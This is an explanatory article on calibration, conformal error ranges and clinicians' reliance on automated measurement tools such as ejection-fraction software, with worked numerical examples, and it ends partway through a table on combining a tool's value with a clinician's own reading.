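# Confidence scores and human correction in automated measurement tools for professionals

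## What the tools do, and what confidence, trust and correction mean

An automated measurement tool is software that turns an image, a signal or a sample into a number, an outline or a category, which a professional then reviews. Hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies use such tools for work that people used to do by hand. Many also report a confidence, which is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right or how far off it may be. The professional can usually accept, change or discard the result, so the final record depends on both the software and the review.

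A good tool does not guarantee a good result. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Access to the model therefore gave physicians only a small part of its advantage.

Measurement is a narrower task than diagnosis, and its steps are easier to follow. The example below is the heart's ejection fraction, the percentage of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Four other measurements appear often in the research. Radiologists read a child's bone age, the maturity of the skeleton in years, from a hand X-ray. Pathologists estimate tumour-cell percentage, the share of cells on a slide that are cancerous, partly to learn whether a sample holds enough tumour for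 genetic testing. Before radiotherapy, clinicians outline organs on a scan so that the treatment plan can spare healthy tissue. Pharmacists confirm pill identity by checking that the tablets in a bottle match the prescription.

### One measurement, from scan to record

Suppose the chamber holds 120 millilitres of blood when full and 49 after it contracts. It has pumped out 71 of the 120 millilitres, or 59%. To measure this by hand, a cardiologist traces the chamber's inner wall on still frames from an ultrasound film that show it at its fullest and emptiest, and a formula converts the outlines into volumes.

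AutoEF, a program from Caption Health, automates the job. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the steps in its *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, sorts ultrasound clips by viewing angle. Another function scores image quality and selects the best clip for each angle, or alerts the user that no clip is good enough. A trained model then estimates the ejection fraction. In the FDA's example, the clinician sees an estimate of "59%", a predicted standard error of "±6%", the label "Normal" and an "80% likelihood" for that label. The screen also shows the clips behind the estimate and a separate value for each angle (55%, 63% and 58%). The clinician may edit the estimate and must accept or reject it for the final report.

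The "±6%" is a standard error, though it is easy to misread as an outer limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the true values lie outside the range from 53 to 65, and 95% lie between roughly 47 and 71. The likelihood of "Normal" comes from the same standard error. If normal begins at 53%, a point at which FDA divides the test patients, the boundary is one standard error below 59. A bell curve then gives about an 84% chance that the true value is above the boundary, close to the 80% in the example. AutoEF bases the standard error on image quality, so a very clear film of an unusual heart could get a small error figure even if the model measures such hearts poorly.

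To test a tool, its developers need a reference value, which they treat as true. Caption Health used measurements that expert cardiologists had made on 186 patient studies from three US institutions. The typical gap between software and expert was 7.21 percentage points, calculated as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap). Some of that gap comes from the experts, whose own measurements vary. FDA cleared a newer tool, Clarius Ejection Fraction AI, on 2 March 2026. The medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces the manufacturer's summary in *Clarius Ejection Fraction AI*. Three reviewers measured the same exams without seeing one another's work, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The software reached 0.78 against the average of all three, but this comparison favors the software because averaging cancels part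 of each reviewer's error. Clarius also excluded poor images and the cases in which the software produced no value.

The Clarius user gets a measurement and can drag crosshairs to adjust it, but the summary describes no confidence figure. The correction workflow is the order and form in which a person sees, accepts, edits or rejects a result, and it varies a good deal between products. In another heart-ultrasound program in Innolitics's files, the sonographer, who does the scanning, may accept all of the automated markup, accept part of it and modify the rest, or ignore it. The physician then reviews the study, which may contain a mix of automated and manual measurements.

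### Confidence, calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is how often an output is right, or how close it comes to the reference value. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. The idea comes from weather forecasting, which is still the usual illustration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a calibrated predictor for which it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated measurement tool is right on 90% of the results to which it gives 90% confidence. When the output is a number, the tool can instead give an error range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range actually contains the reference value. If a tool's 95% ranges contain the reference value in only 80% of scans, the tool is overconfident.

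A tool can have either property without the other. For example, three tools might each sort the same 100 scans into normal and reduced ejection fraction and get 90 right.

| Tool | Confidence it reports | Results that are right | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on every scan | 90 of 100 | No | 0.098 |
| B | 90% on every scan | 90 of 100 | Yes | 0.090 |
| C | 96% on 75 scans, 72% on 25 | 72 of 75, and 18 of 25 | Yes | 0.079 |

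Tool A is accurate but badly calibrated, so its user expects one error and gets ten. Tool B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every scan the same confidence score, so a cardiologist with time to recheck only some of the scans can't use the score to choose which ones. With tool C, a cardiologist who rechecks the 25 low-confidence scans will look at seven of the ten errors. Rechecking 25 of tool B's scans at random would turn up two or three.

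Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the extreme case of a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency. This predictor is calibrated but lacks sharpness, or refinement, the terms that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses for the information a prediction carries. The Brier score in the table reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Tool B's score is 0.0081 lower than tool A's. That difference is the square of the gap between 99% and 90%, and is due entirely to A's miscalibration. Tool C's score is a further 0.0108 lower than B's, entirely because C separates doubtful scans from safe ones.

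Developers often quote a different figure, the expected calibration error, which groups results by reported confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed frequency. This measure does not reward sharpness and can penalise it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a predictor that reports the same base rate for every case can get a lower error than one that reports the true, varying probabilities. This is because the varying probabilities split a limited test set into many small groups, whose observed frequencies differ from the expected ones by chance. A low calibration error in a product brochure therefore does not show that the tool's confidence figure can distinguish more reliable results from less reliable ones.

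Calibration is also a property of a group of results, not of a single result. Two calibrated tools can give the same scan confidence scores of 60% and 30% without contradiction, because each score describes a different set of cases that the tool treats alike. An accurate tool can still be poorly calibrated. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) reports that modern neural classifiers usually are, so someone has to measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy before developers can adjust the reported confidence.

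### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

A well-calibrated confidence score has no effect until someone acts on it. Researchers distinguish trust, which is the user's attitude, from reliance, which is what the user does with the output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser and reject one particular recommendation. Time pressure can also prevent reliance, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

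Questionnaires are a weak guide to behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained. Lee and See cite an older, counterintuitive result in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of failures, and those who scored low detected 18.7%, when automation failed at a constant rate.

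An experimenter can observe reliance directly by asking for a first answer, showing the tool's output, and then asking for a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for cases where the first answer and the output differ and one of them is right.

| First answer | Tool's output | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The tool's | Rightly follows |
| Right | Wrong | The tool's | Wrongly follows (over-reliance) |
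| Right | Wrong | The person's own | Rightly keeps |
| Wrong | Right | The person's own | Wrongly keeps (under-reliance) |

Two rates summarise the table. The first is the share of their own errors that people correct when the tool is right, and the second is the share of their own right answers that they keep when the tool is wrong. Both are needed, because a user who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while a user who never looks at it scores the reverse. For a continuous measurement, the equivalent is the fraction of the gap between the person's first estimate and the tool's value that the person closes. A cardiologist who first says 50%, sees the tool's 60% and settles on 54% has moved four tenths of the way.

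None of this can be inferred from how often the final answer agrees with the tool. Suppose a tool is right on 90% of scans, and a cardiologist who never looks at its output is right on 85% and makes errors independently of it. If the choice is between normal and reduced, they will agree on 78% of scans: 76.5% where both are right and 1.5% where both are wrong. An auditor who saw only the 78% might well report heavy reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people tell colds from influenza and dengue. Because agreement can occur without reliance, they treated cases in which the first answer matched the advice as uninformative about reliance.

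Researchers differ in how they count over-reliance. When a person and a tool start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, some studies record over-reliance because the person accepted a wrong output, while Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted such cases, ten left them out, and two used another scheme. Published rates of over-reliance may therefore rest on different definitions. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the concepts are better tested than their application to professionals.

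The method also has a limitation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that participants can form their own prediction, partly to rule out people who anchor solely on the recommendation. An AutoEF user can see 59% on the screen without first forming a prediction. In ordinary use nobody records a first answer, so the four outcomes cannot be observed, and anchoring solely on the recommendation may be common.

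### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. A cardiologist may accept a measurement of 59% even though the software traced the chamber wall in the wrong place. Or a radiologist may miss a fracture on a hand X-ray because the bone-age tool, which does not look for fractures, flagged nothing. Editing the output cannot correct the second error, because the output contains nothing about fractures.

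Anchoring is the pull of a first number or outline on the final judgement, and it can affect even people who check the tool's output. For example, a cardiologist who would have measured 48% unaided sees the tool's 59%, finds it too high and corrects it to 55%. The edit looks careful in the log, but the result is still seven points above the unaided measurement. This shift is harmful only if 48% was the better value, which can be judged only against a reference value. If the tool is more accurate than the cardiologist, moving towards its value improves the record. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form a view before they consult the system and then investigate any disagreement, but presents this as a conceptual ideal and has no data on how many clinicians work that way.

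### Origins in cockpits and control rooms

These concepts are older than medical AI. By the mid-1990s, researchers had studied cockpit automation for over a decade, and the National Academies had noted similar effects on human performance in process control, shipping, ground transport and medical systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. If one check in 1,000 has a fault, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 5% of healthy checks will produce about 50 false alarms for each true one. Parasuraman and Riley also held designers and managers responsible. They used "abuse" for automating a function without regard to its effect on the people who must work with it, and argued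 that this can promote both misuse and disuse.

Lee and See examined why people misuse or neglect machines. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argued that trust should match capability, both on average and as capability varies between functions and from one moment to the next. A radiotherapy planner might have good reason to trust a tool's outline of the lungs and to doubt its outline of the bowel on the same scan. A confidence figure for each outline can help the planner decide which to trust, provided that the figure is right.

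## Theory: giving a measurement an error range that holds

Calibration is a property of a group of results, so checking it requires many results with reference values. The check is easiest when the output is yes or no, such as whether an ejection fraction is normal.

### Checking yes/no outputs

A reliability diagram plots the share of results that were right against the confidence the tool reported. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident tool's points fall below it. Few results share exactly the same confidence, so an analyst first sorts them into bins and plots one point per bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reduced the diagram to a single number with the expected calibration error:

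ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of results and n_b the number in bin b. The other two terms are the share of that bin's results that were right and their average confidence. Suppose a tool has sorted 200 scans into normal and reduced:

| Results in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 3.5 |
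| 60 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 40 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to an expected calibration error of 6 points. The tool is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one, and the formula counts both as error.

Opposite errors can cancel within a bin, however, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, a bin might hold 50 results at 92% confidence, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 98% confidence, of which 46 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero, even though the results with higher confidence are right less often. The figure also depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as inherently biased. Two manufacturers' figures are therefore hard to compare unless both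 used the same bins and similar test sets.

A low overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration on the patients who matter most. If a condition is rare, patients who have it add little to the average. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that models for classifying clinical conditions had substantially higher calibration error on positive cases than on negative ones, whatever the number of bins. The problem is extreme when software outlines organs, because it gives a confidence to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A scan can contain more than 100 million voxels, and most are background that is easy to tell from the organ. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends giving every bin equal weight, so that voxels near the organ's edge count for more.

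### Where raw uncertainty comes from

A neural network that chooses between categories first produces a raw score for each one. The softmax function turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100%, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 4 for "normal" and 1 for "reduced" become 95% and 5%. This calculation does not ensure that results given 95% are right 95% of the time.

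Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this overconfidence to training, because once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence still lowers the penalty that training minimises. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

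Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number before the softmax step. The developer chooses the number using held-out cases, which were not used in training. Dividing the scores of 4 and 1 by two lowers the confidence from 95% to 82% and leaves the chosen category unchanged. Later results are more mixed. *VOLTA* (2026) surveys this work and reports that some newer designs, including vision transformers, are both accurate and well calibrated, and that one evaluation found temperature scaling less effective than earlier reports had suggested. Developers therefore have to measure each network's calibration rather than assume a standard amount of overconfidence.

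For a measured quantity, such as ejection fraction or bone age, the property to check is the coverage of the error ranges. Developers can estimate the raw uncertainty for these ranges in several ways. They can train several models and use the spread of their answers, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout). They can also train a network to output a standard deviation along with its estimate, or to predict quantiles, such as the values below which 5% and 95% of the reference values should fall. All of these methods can go wrong. For example, several models trained on the same scans may agree with one another and share the same mistake.

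In *The segmentation ceiling*, Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026) compared two of these sources on 1,277 heart-ultrasound videos from Stanford University Hospital. They first ran a network 20 times per video with random units switched off, a method called dropout. The spread of the 20 answers did not correlate with the error in ejection fraction. They used dropout only in the final part of the network, so the result is little evidence about dropout used throughout.

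A network trained to output its own standard deviation did better, but it was overconfident. A range of two standard deviations either side should contain about 95% of reference values, and these ranges contained 74%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported standard deviation was a little over half the size it should have been. The researchers then chose a single multiplier on 1,288 other videos and applied it unchanged to the test set, which raised coverage to 93%. Because the multiplier scaled every range by the same factor, it could not make the network better at giving wider ranges to the scans with larger errors, and the correlation between reported standard deviation and actual error stayed at a modest 0.29. Training the network to output a standard deviation also made its estimates less accurate, with an average error of 4.49 points, against 4.08 for a network trained on the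 value alone.

### Split conformal prediction

A multiplier chosen by trial on held-out cases comes with no guarantee. Split conformal prediction is a way of choosing it that does. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed conformal methods in the 1990s, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the split version as the most widely used. With 19 calibration scans and a 90% target, it works like this:

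1. Train the tool and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on 19 scans that played no part in the training, and record the gap between each output and its reference value, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the gaps. In ejection-fraction points they might be 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 3.9, 4.4, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 6.6, 7.4, 8.3, 9.6 and 13.2.
4. Multiply the target by the number of scans plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18, so take the 18th smallest gap, which is 9.6.
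5. Give every new estimate a range of 9.6 points either side. An estimate of 59% gets a range from 49.4% to 68.6%.

If the next patient's scan comes from the same source as the other 19, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the gaps are sorted together. The range misses the reference value only if the new gap is one of the two largest, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of covering that value.

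The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new scan is no different in kind from the calibration scans, so any order of the 20 is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the network doesn't have to be accurate. The "plus one" in step 4 matters with small samples. Someone who took the 17th gap, because 90% of 19 is about 17, would get 85% coverage. With fewer than nine calibration scans, no finite range can guarantee 90% coverage.

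The guarantee covers how often the range is right, but not how wide it is. A tool that produced random numbers would also get valid ranges, but they would be too wide to use. A fixed half-width also gives a clear film and a blurred one equally wide ranges. A common solution is to divide each calibration gap by the tool's own standard deviation for that scan, then use the 18th smallest ratio as a multiplier for new scans. If the multiplier is 1.6, a scan with a standard deviation of 3 points gets a range of 4.8 points either side, and a scan with 6 points gets 9.6.

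The quantile version starts from a network that predicts a lower and an upper limit. For each calibration scan, the developer records the distance from the reference value to the nearer limit, counted as negative if the value lies inside the range. The developer then extends both ends of each new predicted range by the 18th smallest of these distances. If it is 2 percentage points, a predicted range of 50% to 66% becomes 48% to 68%. A negative distance would narrow the range. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this version because a standard deviation may not have a fixed relation to the 5th and 95th percentiles.

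Conformal methods are less useful for yes/no outputs, where the "range" is a set containing "normal", "reduced" or both. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give two ways for a tool to reach 90% coverage on 100 cases. It might give 80 correct single answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 answers of "both". Or it might answer "both" 90 times and be wrong on the other 10. Either tool meets the guarantee, although the second is worthless.

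### One calibration set, many patients

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A different set of 19 scans would have given a different 18th gap. If the set happens to contain mostly easy scans, the half-width will be too small, and the same half-width is used for every later patient.

The size of this effect follows from the same ranking argument. With 19 calibration scans and a 90% target, the tool's true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points. About one calibration set in five gives coverage below 85%, and about one in twelve gives coverage below 80%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the permitted share of misses and n is the number of calibration cases. The standard deviation shrinks to about 1 point with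 999 cases, and would be about 2.2 points with 186, the number of patient studies on which Caption Health tested AutoEF.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues use this variation to criticize a common argument for conformal prediction in medicine. Advocates often recommend it because medical data are scarce and its guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. Kladny and colleagues argue that the guarantee describes an average over many fresh calibration sets, whereas a hospital would calibrate once, or rarely, and then use the tool on many patients. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue and calibrated it repeatedly on small sets. With sets of ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

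The theory predicts that figure. With ten cases and a 90% target, the rule selects the largest of the ten scores. Coverage then falls below 85% only if all ten cases come from the easiest 85% of images, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. In the experiment, the shortfall disappeared once the sets contained 200 images.

The critique is right about how people use the theorem, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Angelopoulos and Bates had already described the same distribution of coverage and suggested using about 1,000 calibration cases. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that with that many, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. A developer with few cases can use wider ranges to make low coverage less likely. Setting the range by the largest of 29 gaps gives at least 90%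 coverage for 95% of calibration sets, because the chance that all 29 cases come from the easiest 90% is about 5%. Average coverage is then about 97%, so most users get wider ranges than they need. A buyer who sees "90% coverage" should ask how many calibration cases the figure is based on.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that the finite test set used to check the coverage also adds randomness. If a tool's true coverage is 90%, its error ranges will usually contain the correct value for 84 to 96 of 100 test patients.

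### Patients whom the average leaves out

Even with a large calibration set, the misses can all fall on the same kind of patient. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a tool whose error range always covers the reference value for 90% of the population and never covers it for the other 10%, so its overall coverage is exactly 90%. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give a milder example in which coverage is 94% for men and 85% for women. With equal numbers of each, overall coverage is 89.5%, and an auditor who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong.

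Mehrtens and colleagues found such a pattern in real images. They calibrated a classifier for seven skin conditions on 500 cases, and its overall coverage met the target. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, but below it for every other class, including melanoma. A similar problem is likely with ejection fraction. The network that Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues trained tended to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones, and its data included few hearts with low values. A range with a half-width that suits the average patient would probably miss the true value too often in patients with weak hearts. The version of their network that produces its own standard deviation gave wider ranges to low values, which should reduce the problem.

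Group-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, addresses this by sorting the calibration cases into groups, such as men and women, and calculating a separate half-width for each. The guarantee then holds within every group, but coverage varies more because each group has fewer cases. With a single set of 1,000 cases, coverage has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Splitting the set into ten groups of 100 raises this to about 3 points in each group. Dividing it by two sexes, five age bands and three makes of scanner produces 30 groups of about 33 cases, and the standard deviation rises to 5 points. Bellotti and Zhao tried the method on skin images and found that it brought coverage in small groups closer to the target but made the sets of possible diagnoses larger. The guarantee applies only to the groups the developer defines, and no method can guarantee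 coverage for each individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

An alternative is to let the width vary smoothly and keep all the calibration cases together. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that predicts changes in medication for Parkinson's disease. One model estimates whether the dose needs to change, and a second predicts by how much. The method widens the dose range as the first model's uncertainty increases. The researchers had 631 hospital admissions and set aside a fifth for calibration, so dividing those into three groups would have left at most about 42 cases in each. With the continuous method, ranges for the cases with the least uncertainty were 38.9% narrower than standard conformal ranges, and overall coverage held. Unlike separate groups, however, the method does not guarantee coverage at each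 level of uncertainty.

### From an outline to an area

Many tools draw an outline first and calculate the measurement from it. The error range therefore has to reflect how uncertainty about the outline affects the measurement, since small errors in the outline can cause large errors in the result. For the heart that holds 120 millilitres when full and 49 after it contracts, the ejection fraction is still 59% if the software overestimates both volumes by 10%, because the errors cancel. If it overestimates only the smaller volume, the result drops to 55%.

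Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues derived the general relation:

error in EF ≈ (1 − EF) × s × √(2(1 − r))

Here s is the typical relative error in the outlined area, and r is the correlation between the errors in the full and the contracted frame. For a standard outlining network, the researchers measured an s of 13.8% and an r of 0.52. At an ejection fraction of 60%, these values give an error of 5.4 percentage points. At 30%, they would give about 9.5. The network's outlines had a Dice coefficient of about 0.92, where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline, so good overlap does not ensure a precise measurement. The calculation uses areas instead of the volumes in the clinical formula, and the researchers expect the error in volumes to be larger.

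One way to get a range is to generate many plausible versions of the image. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) produces 20 reconstructions of the full heart and 20 of the contracted heart from the scanner's data, and outlines the chamber in each. Pairing every full-heart reconstruction with every contracted one gives 400 ejection fractions. Their spread is the raw uncertainty, which a conformal step then adjusts.

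*COMPASS* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) instead works inside the outlining network, which gives each pixel a score and outlines the pixels whose scores are high enough. Raising every score expands the outline, and lowering every score shrinks it. For each calibration image, the simpler version of COMPASS finds the smallest shift that, applied in both directions, produces a range of areas containing the reference area. It then sorts these shifts and uses the conformal rule to choose one for all future images. For a new image, the software shifts the scores up and down by that amount and reports the two resulting areas as the ends of the range. The range is narrow when a lesion has a sharp edge, because the shift hardly changes the area, and wider when the edge is blurred, because the same shift moves the outline much further.

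A second version shifts features deeper inside the network, in the direction that changes the area most. Cheung and colleagues compared it with the plain method, which takes the conformal half-width directly from errors in area. The average widths of the 90% ranges, in square pixels, were as follows.

| What the network outlines | Plain method | COMPASS, deeper version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
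| Skin lesions | 1,813 | 1,179 | 35% |
| Gut polyps | 6,237 | 4,056 | 35% |
| Thyroid nodules | 3,076 | 2,444 | 21% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3,509 | 3,160 | 10% |

Both methods reached about the same coverage, so the narrower ranges are a real gain. The advantage is smaller against a network trained to draw an inner and an outer limit. For skin lesions, COMPASS's ranges were 13% narrower than that network's at the 90% level and 1% narrower at the 85% level. COMPASS depends on the area growing steadily as the shift increases. Cheung and colleagues confirmed that it does in their four tasks, and recommend a slower search across all shifts where it doesn't.

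### New scanners and new patients

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which is often untrue in hospitals. In brain imaging, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists differences between sites in magnet strength, manufacturers' scanning sequences and patient demographics, any of which can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

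The loss of coverage can be severe. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models of chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Their coverage reached 97% on data similar to the calibration data but fell to 22–25% on records from another population. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of those patients. About three quarters of these answers were wrong, but a user would have seen nothing unusual on the screen.

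Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others. Coverage fell below the target at the new clinics, and recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics restored it. This is encouraging, but the images were small patches from a dataset of only 50 slides, so 1,000 patches represent far fewer than 1,000 patients. Coverage also missed the target when the researchers kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour images. A tool can therefore lose its guarantee when it moves from a screening programme to a cancer centre, even if the scanners are identical.

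A developer who knows how the two populations differ can reweight the old calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a calibration set that is half infants and half adults, for a hospital where 5% of patients are infants. Each infant's case gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9. By the usual formula, this weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 cases to about 550. It also assumes that the relation between image and true value is the same in both places, so it cannot correct for a scanner that makes the same heart look different.

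When the weights are unknown, a second model can estimate them by learning to distinguish calibration images from new ones. Cheung and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of easy and difficult cases in two of their datasets. Only the deeper version of COMPASS, with weights estimated from inside the network, kept its target coverage in both. They caution that the estimated weights become unreliable when the new images differ greatly from the calibration images.

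Before relying on a tool's 90% error ranges, a hospital can check them by having staff measure 50 local cases by hand. If the ranges still hold, about five should miss the hand measurement. Eleven or more misses would be good reason to recalibrate, because ranges that still hold would miss that often in fewer than one in 100 such checks.

### Reference values that are themselves uncertain

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the reference value, which may differ from the true value when experts disagree. AutoEF's typical gap from the expert value was 7.21 points. Suppose the experts' random error was 4 points. The software's true error would then be 6 points, because the squares of independent errors add up (36 + 16 = 52, and the square root of 52 is 7.21). A 90% range calibrated against the experts would extend 11.9 points either side, assuming the errors follow bell curves. It would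 contain the true value about 95% of the time, so it would be wider than necessary.

Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, showed the same effect in bone age. They added random errors to the calibration ages of a public set of children's hand X-rays. Ranges with a 90% target then covered 94% of the original ages and were 42% wider than ranges calibrated on those ages. Their correction uses an estimate of the noise to approximate the threshold that the original ages would have given. It brought coverage back to 90% and removed most of the excess width. Moderate errors in the noise estimate changed coverage by less than a percentage point. However, the added errors did not depend on the image, and real disagreement between radiologists may be greatest on the hardest X-rays.

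A corrected range can also look wrong to the person who checks it. In the AutoEF illustration, a range calibrated to the true value would extend 9.9 points either side of the measurement and miss the true value on one scan in ten. If a cardiologist's own readings have a random error of 4 points, they would fall outside that range on about one scan in six.

When a tool assigns categories, there may also be no single correct answer. Developers often use the majority vote of several experts as the reference. If three of five pathologists choose one category and two choose another, the vote records the first as certain. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) argues that more opinions often will not resolve such disagreement, and that covering the majority label is then not the same as covering the true range of expert judgement.

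*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that random noise in the reference values typically produces ranges that contain the true value more often than the stated rate, apart from a few adversarial cases. Shared bias is more dangerous. If a hospital's cardiologists habitually trace the chamber wall too far inwards, a tool trained on their tracings will do the same. If it is then calibrated against tracings by the same cardiologists, its measurements will differ little from theirs, and it will receive narrow ranges around a biased value. More cases from that hospital would make those ranges more stable without removing the bias. To detect the bias, someone has to compare the tool's measurements with those from another group of experts or another method, such as cardiac MRI.

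## Theory: how a professional should combine the tool's value with their own

An error range shows a professional how far off the tool's value may be. The professional often has their own reading too, but the record has room for only one number. Suppose a cardiologist measures an ejection fraction of 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the tool reports 58%, with a standard deviation of 4.

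### The best weighted average

If the two errors are independent and neither measurement has a systematic bias, the most precise combination weights each value by the inverse of its squared standard deviation:

weight on tool = σ_own² / (σ_own² + σ_tool²)

The tool's value gets a weight of 36/52, or 0.69, and the cardiologist's own value gets the other 0.31. The combined estimate is 50 + 0.69 × 8 = 55.5%. Its standard deviation is √(36 × 16 / 52), or 3.3 points, which is smaller than either value's own standard deviation because independent errors partly cancel.

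The weight doesn't have to be exact. A plain average of the two values has a standard deviation of 3.6, and any weight on the tool between 0.38 and 1 gives a lower standard deviation than the tool alone. A cardiologist who moves 40% of the way from their own value to the tool's gets 3.9, which is slightly better than the tool alone and well below the 6 they would get by ignoring it.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. A blurred film misleads the person and the software alike, and a tool that learned from a department's tracings will share the department's habits. Anchoring creates a further link, since a cardiologist who saw 58% before measuring has probably let some of the tool's error into their own figure. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the formulas that particle physicists use for such cases, where ρ is the correlation between the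 two errors:

weight on tool = (σ_own² − ρσ_ownσ_tool) / (σ_own² + σ_tool² − 2ρσ_ownσ_tool)

variance of the result = σ_own²σ_tool²(1 − ρ²) / (σ_own² + σ_tool² − 2ρσ_ownσ_tool)

For the cardiologist's 50% and the tool's 58%, they give:

| Correlation of errors | Weight on tool | Combined value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 55.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 56.9% | 3.9 |
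| 0.67 | 1.00 | 58.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 59.9% | 3.9 |

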